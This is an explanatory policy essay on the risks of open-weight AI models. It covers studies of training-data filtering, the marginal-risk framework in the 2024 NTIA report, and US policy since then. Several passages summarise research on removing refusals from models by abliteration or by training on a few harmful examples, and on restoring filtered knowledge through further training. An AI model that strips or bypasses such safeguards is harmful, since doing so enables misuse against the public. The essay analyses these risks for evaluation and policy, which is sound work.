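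The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that could matter for weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards for open-weight models had generally failed within a few hundred.

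Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. This limitation matters for local models because a user can connect one to a search tool or paste in a paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

A more recent paper, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is less encouraging about filtering by itself. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents most related to it, up to 20% of the training text. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

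They got a better result by also adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and the advantage over filtering grew with model size. The model also lost some ability in biology, though much less than in medicine. Two million tokens is still not much for someone with a collection of medical papers, and is about a ten-thousandth of the model's training data.

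The figure of 0.1 million tokens is hard to compare with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and it can improve at that partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. Medicine is also broad and overlaps with the biology left in the training data. Both teams used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so neither experiment shows how long a filtered version of a current model would resist a capable attacker.

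Filters that delete whole documents can also throw away useful text, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted passages, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper's method filters individual tokens instead. The paper also says that most leading developers already do some basic filtering.

Filtering training data suits subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus. It is much less useful against fake emails from an IT department, because a model learns to write those from ordinary office emails, which no developer is going to remove. Filtering also can't change the uncensored models already on people's computers.

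## Marginal risk and the 2024 NTIA report

Someone who uses an uncensored model to write a phishing email could perhaps have got a similar one from ChatGPT or copied an old scam. The argument for restricting open weights therefore depends on how much they add to what people can already do. Researchers call this marginal risk, and it was the US government's main test when it considered restrictions in 2024.

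### How to measure an addition

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the amount by which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks. Most of the paper's 25 authors work at universities, but some work for Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which all benefit from open models.

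Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger, but could not by itself show that open weights had increased it.

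"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its own method for assessing marginal risk to the automated detection of security flaws, and finds that open models add little risk. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. The estimate assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that better models will not give attackers the advantage. Models have improved greatly since the paper appeared in February 2024, so the estimate needs to be redone.

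The method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits and covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which an AI system takes control.

### Three conditions and a phishing email

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, asked for a report on open weights. NTIA received 332 public comments, which generally supported using marginal risk, and published its report in July 2024. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions:

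1. It is greater with open weights than with comparable closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
3. Future releases would add to it, beyond what weights already in circulation make possible.

The third condition exists because nobody can recall released weights. A restriction works best on models that are not yet public, so NTIA considered this condition most relevant to policies that would limit releases.

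A fraudster could run an uncensored model with eight billion weights on a laptop and use it to write emails that appear to come from a company's IT department. This case probably meets the first condition. A closed model might write the same email, but its provider could spot the pattern and close the account. How much that matters depends on how well providers' safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer.

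The second condition is harder to meet. Criminals sent convincing phishing emails long before language models existed, and email filters can catch a scam whoever wrote it. A model can still save time, or write fluent Danish for someone who speaks none. But the comparison also includes smaller AI models, which NTIA defines as those with fewer than ten billion weights. The fraudster's model is below that threshold, so it is part of the baseline. As it gets better at phishing, a larger model appears to add less.

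The third condition almost certainly fails, because model hubs already hold thousands of uncensored models that the fraudster could still use if the next release were stopped. A new model would help the fraudster only if it wrote noticeably more persuasive emails.

NTIA still thought that, in the near term, open weights might help cyberattackers most with phishing and similar deception. But even a serious harm can fail the conditions if restricting future weights would do little to prevent it. Better email filters, which NTIA also suggests, would probably do more.

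### Where NTIA did find added risk

NTIA found, however, that open-weight models increased the risk of sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of people made without their consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. Making a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software, but now it takes an open-weight image model and a set of pictures to train it on. A closed provider can block such requests more easily. The volume of new images can also overwhelm website moderators and the police.

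Kapoor and colleagues agree about intimate images. The abuse predates these models. By 2020, a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques. But people can adapt an open-weight model to imitate a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, others can use it without any expertise.

The evidence also included cases with real victims, whereas for many other threats it was about what a model might do. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than information already on the internet, though it expected that future models might.

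Image models met the first two conditions, but banning them was still not practical. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which NTIA names as a source of the problem, has only 860 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.7 GB, less than half the size of a compressed 7B language model. Kapoor and colleagues note that many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and conclude that stopping their spread is generally not feasible. They think governments and websites can and should crack down on versions tailored for abuse and on the images themselves.

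### Local running and the ten-billion limit

NTIA repeatedly cites the ability to run models locally in its report, both as a benefit and as a risk of open weights. Running a model locally protects sensitive data and limits monitoring. It also hides what foreign governments do with the model. A US developer cannot tell when or how a foreign military is using its weights for research, and armed forces can run a downloaded model where network connections are poor.

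The report names llama.cpp in an endnote about competition but not in its main text. The endnote cites Hugging Face's comment that people have adapted open-weight models to run on single graphics cards and even ordinary processors, which makes them less dependent on cloud companies.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* has a large gap in its coverage of home use. The executive order defined the models of concern as having at least "tens of billions" of weights, and NTIA left out those with fewer than ten billion. The report acknowledges this as a limitation, since many capable open-weight models were smaller. These smaller models were also the easiest to fit on a laptop.

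NTIA's *Recommendations* illustrate how poorly size measures ability with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was released after the order and beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. The order's definition covers the 70B model but not the 8B one. At 4 bits per weight, the older model needs about 35 GB of memory and the newer one about 4 GB, so performance that had required an expensive workstation was now possible on an ordinary laptop, using a model outside the report's scope.

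NTIA did not apply the ten-billion-weight limit consistently. Its strongest finding of added risk, on abuse imagery, came entirely from models below the limit, because no open-weight image model exceeded it at the time. NTIA was right to include these models, but the same reasoning would have justified examining small language models more closely.

Home computers have since caught up with the definition, now that a good gaming PC can run Qwen3.8-27B.

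### Monitor, but do not restrict

NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them in the future. It also argued that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to find out whether one was justified. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions included licensing models before release and barring model hubs from hosting certain weights. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this monitoring properly.

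An appendix to NTIA's report gives an example of how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. In the example, if someone with a relevant master's degree could make one with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and the seller had to track purchases, the government should do nothing. NTIA left the real thresholds to experts.

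The plan depends on advance warning. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Officials could test the closed model and decide what to do before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

Estimates of this period varied widely in the comments that NTIA quotes. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said that open-weight models had once needed about 28 months to approach a closed rival but had more recently needed about eight. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. These figures date from 2024 and concern the best open-weight models, many of which were too large for a home computer.

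The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run at home on a single top-end gaming card were matching the best models of any kind within about a year of their release. That estimate is now more than a year old. It also relies on benchmarks, which may overstate small models' abilities, so the lag in everyday work could be longer. But even a two-year lag would leave little time to detect a danger, agree on a rule and bring it into force.

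NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after a dangerous model, closed or open, had been released. This may be tolerable if a closed model comes first, but if the first model with a dangerous ability has open weights, there is no time to restrict it before the weights are public.

Anthony Barrett, whose comment NTIA cites, proposed that developers who plan to publish weights first offer the model through a more controlled service, and publish only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This would reveal common problems, but a careful attacker could wait for the weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that within a month of the release of Evo, an AI model for biology, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect people. A hosted trial of the original model would also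 have failed to test that version. The centre wanted the government to have export controls on open weights ready, but not to impose them straight away.

### Testing a model after removing its refusals

A developer cannot judge the risk of publishing a model's weights by testing only the version that refuses harmful requests, because users can remove its safety training. NTIA cites researchers who did this to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

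In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety research organisation FAR.AI released software that tests models before and after such changes. They tried it on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and on a range of Qwen 2.5 models. They removed refusals from most of these models both by abliteration and by further training. One version of the training used only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

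The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while altered versions complied with up to 95%. The researchers tested knowledge separately, using multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly affected it. Abliteration also left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged, but further training usually lowered it.

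To estimate how dangerous a model could be, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied its accuracy by its rate of compliance. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time once their refusals were removed, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models, with refusals intact, scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Tests of the original models therefore did not show how much more the larger ones could do for someone who removed the refusals.

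The scores are only a rough guide. Random guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so the smallest model knows less than its 55% score suggests. Picking the right answer from four is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The toolkit compares each model with an altered version of itself, so it does not measure marginal risk. Measuring it would require comparing each model with a search engine, a closed model and the open-weight models that people already have.

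Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss open-weight models the following month, before releasing them. It trained one version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks and another at hacking. Both performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. gpt-oss seemed to add only slightly to what people could already do in biology with other companies' open-weight models.

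This test was much more relevant than checking whether the original model refused. But a downloaded model as capable as o3 would lack the filters and bans that OpenAI could apply to o3, so the comparison with o3 is reassuring mainly because o3 was itself below the threshold. The comparison with other open-weight models is less reassuring because their abilities keep improving.

### When every release raises the baseline

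Advocates of open weights favor judging models by marginal risk because it prevents a double standard. Without it, a government might ban an open-weight model for explaining something that ChatGPT or a library book would explain just as well. NTIA likewise wanted to avoid stricter rules for open weights than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Databricks, a software company, told NTIA that the benefits so clearly outweighed the marginal risks that developers should be free to publish even the most capable models.

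Small marginal increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a country could carry out a certain attack using existing tools, and a regulator blocks any model that would raise that number by more than 15%. Ten models come out in succession, each raising the number by 10%. All ten pass, but the number has grown from 100 to 259.

Now suppose the regulator instead compares every model with the original 100 and allows a total increase of 50%. The first four releases raise the number to 146. The fifth would raise it to 161, so the regulator blocks it. Its developer could fairly complain that it added the same 10% as each of the others. If a similar model were already available from another country, blocking this one might not protect anybody.

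Comparing a new model with existing weights is the right way to decide whether blocking its release would help, but deciding how much total risk a country should accept requires a limit that stays fixed as models improve. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The weapons example in its appendix works like a fixed limit because it depends on who could make a weapon with a model's help, regardless of how little the latest model contributed.

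The invented example also holds defences constant, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders respond and can use AI themselves. Companies might fix the weakness the attack relies on, and the number could fall between releases. That is more plausible for software, which a company can update overnight, than for a new virus.

### US policy since the report

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA's report was only advice, so there were no restrictions to undo. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured openness more strongly than the report had, encouraging open-weight models and leaving the decision to publish weights to developers. It also called for the government to test powerful models for national-security risks and Chinese models for censorship and security problems. Some of the monitoring that NTIA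 wanted therefore remained policy, but the plan did not adopt NTIA's system of thresholds for restricting weights.

The international position has changed more. In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and it worried about rival governments using American weights. By July 2026 the largest open-weight model came from Moonshot in China, and Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most popular for home use.

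NTIA had warned that American restrictions would achieve little unless other countries capable of building such models adopted similar restrictions. An American limit on publishing weights would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. The government could order American hubs to remove these companies' models, but a GGUF file downloaded from a foreign site would run in llama.cpp just as well.
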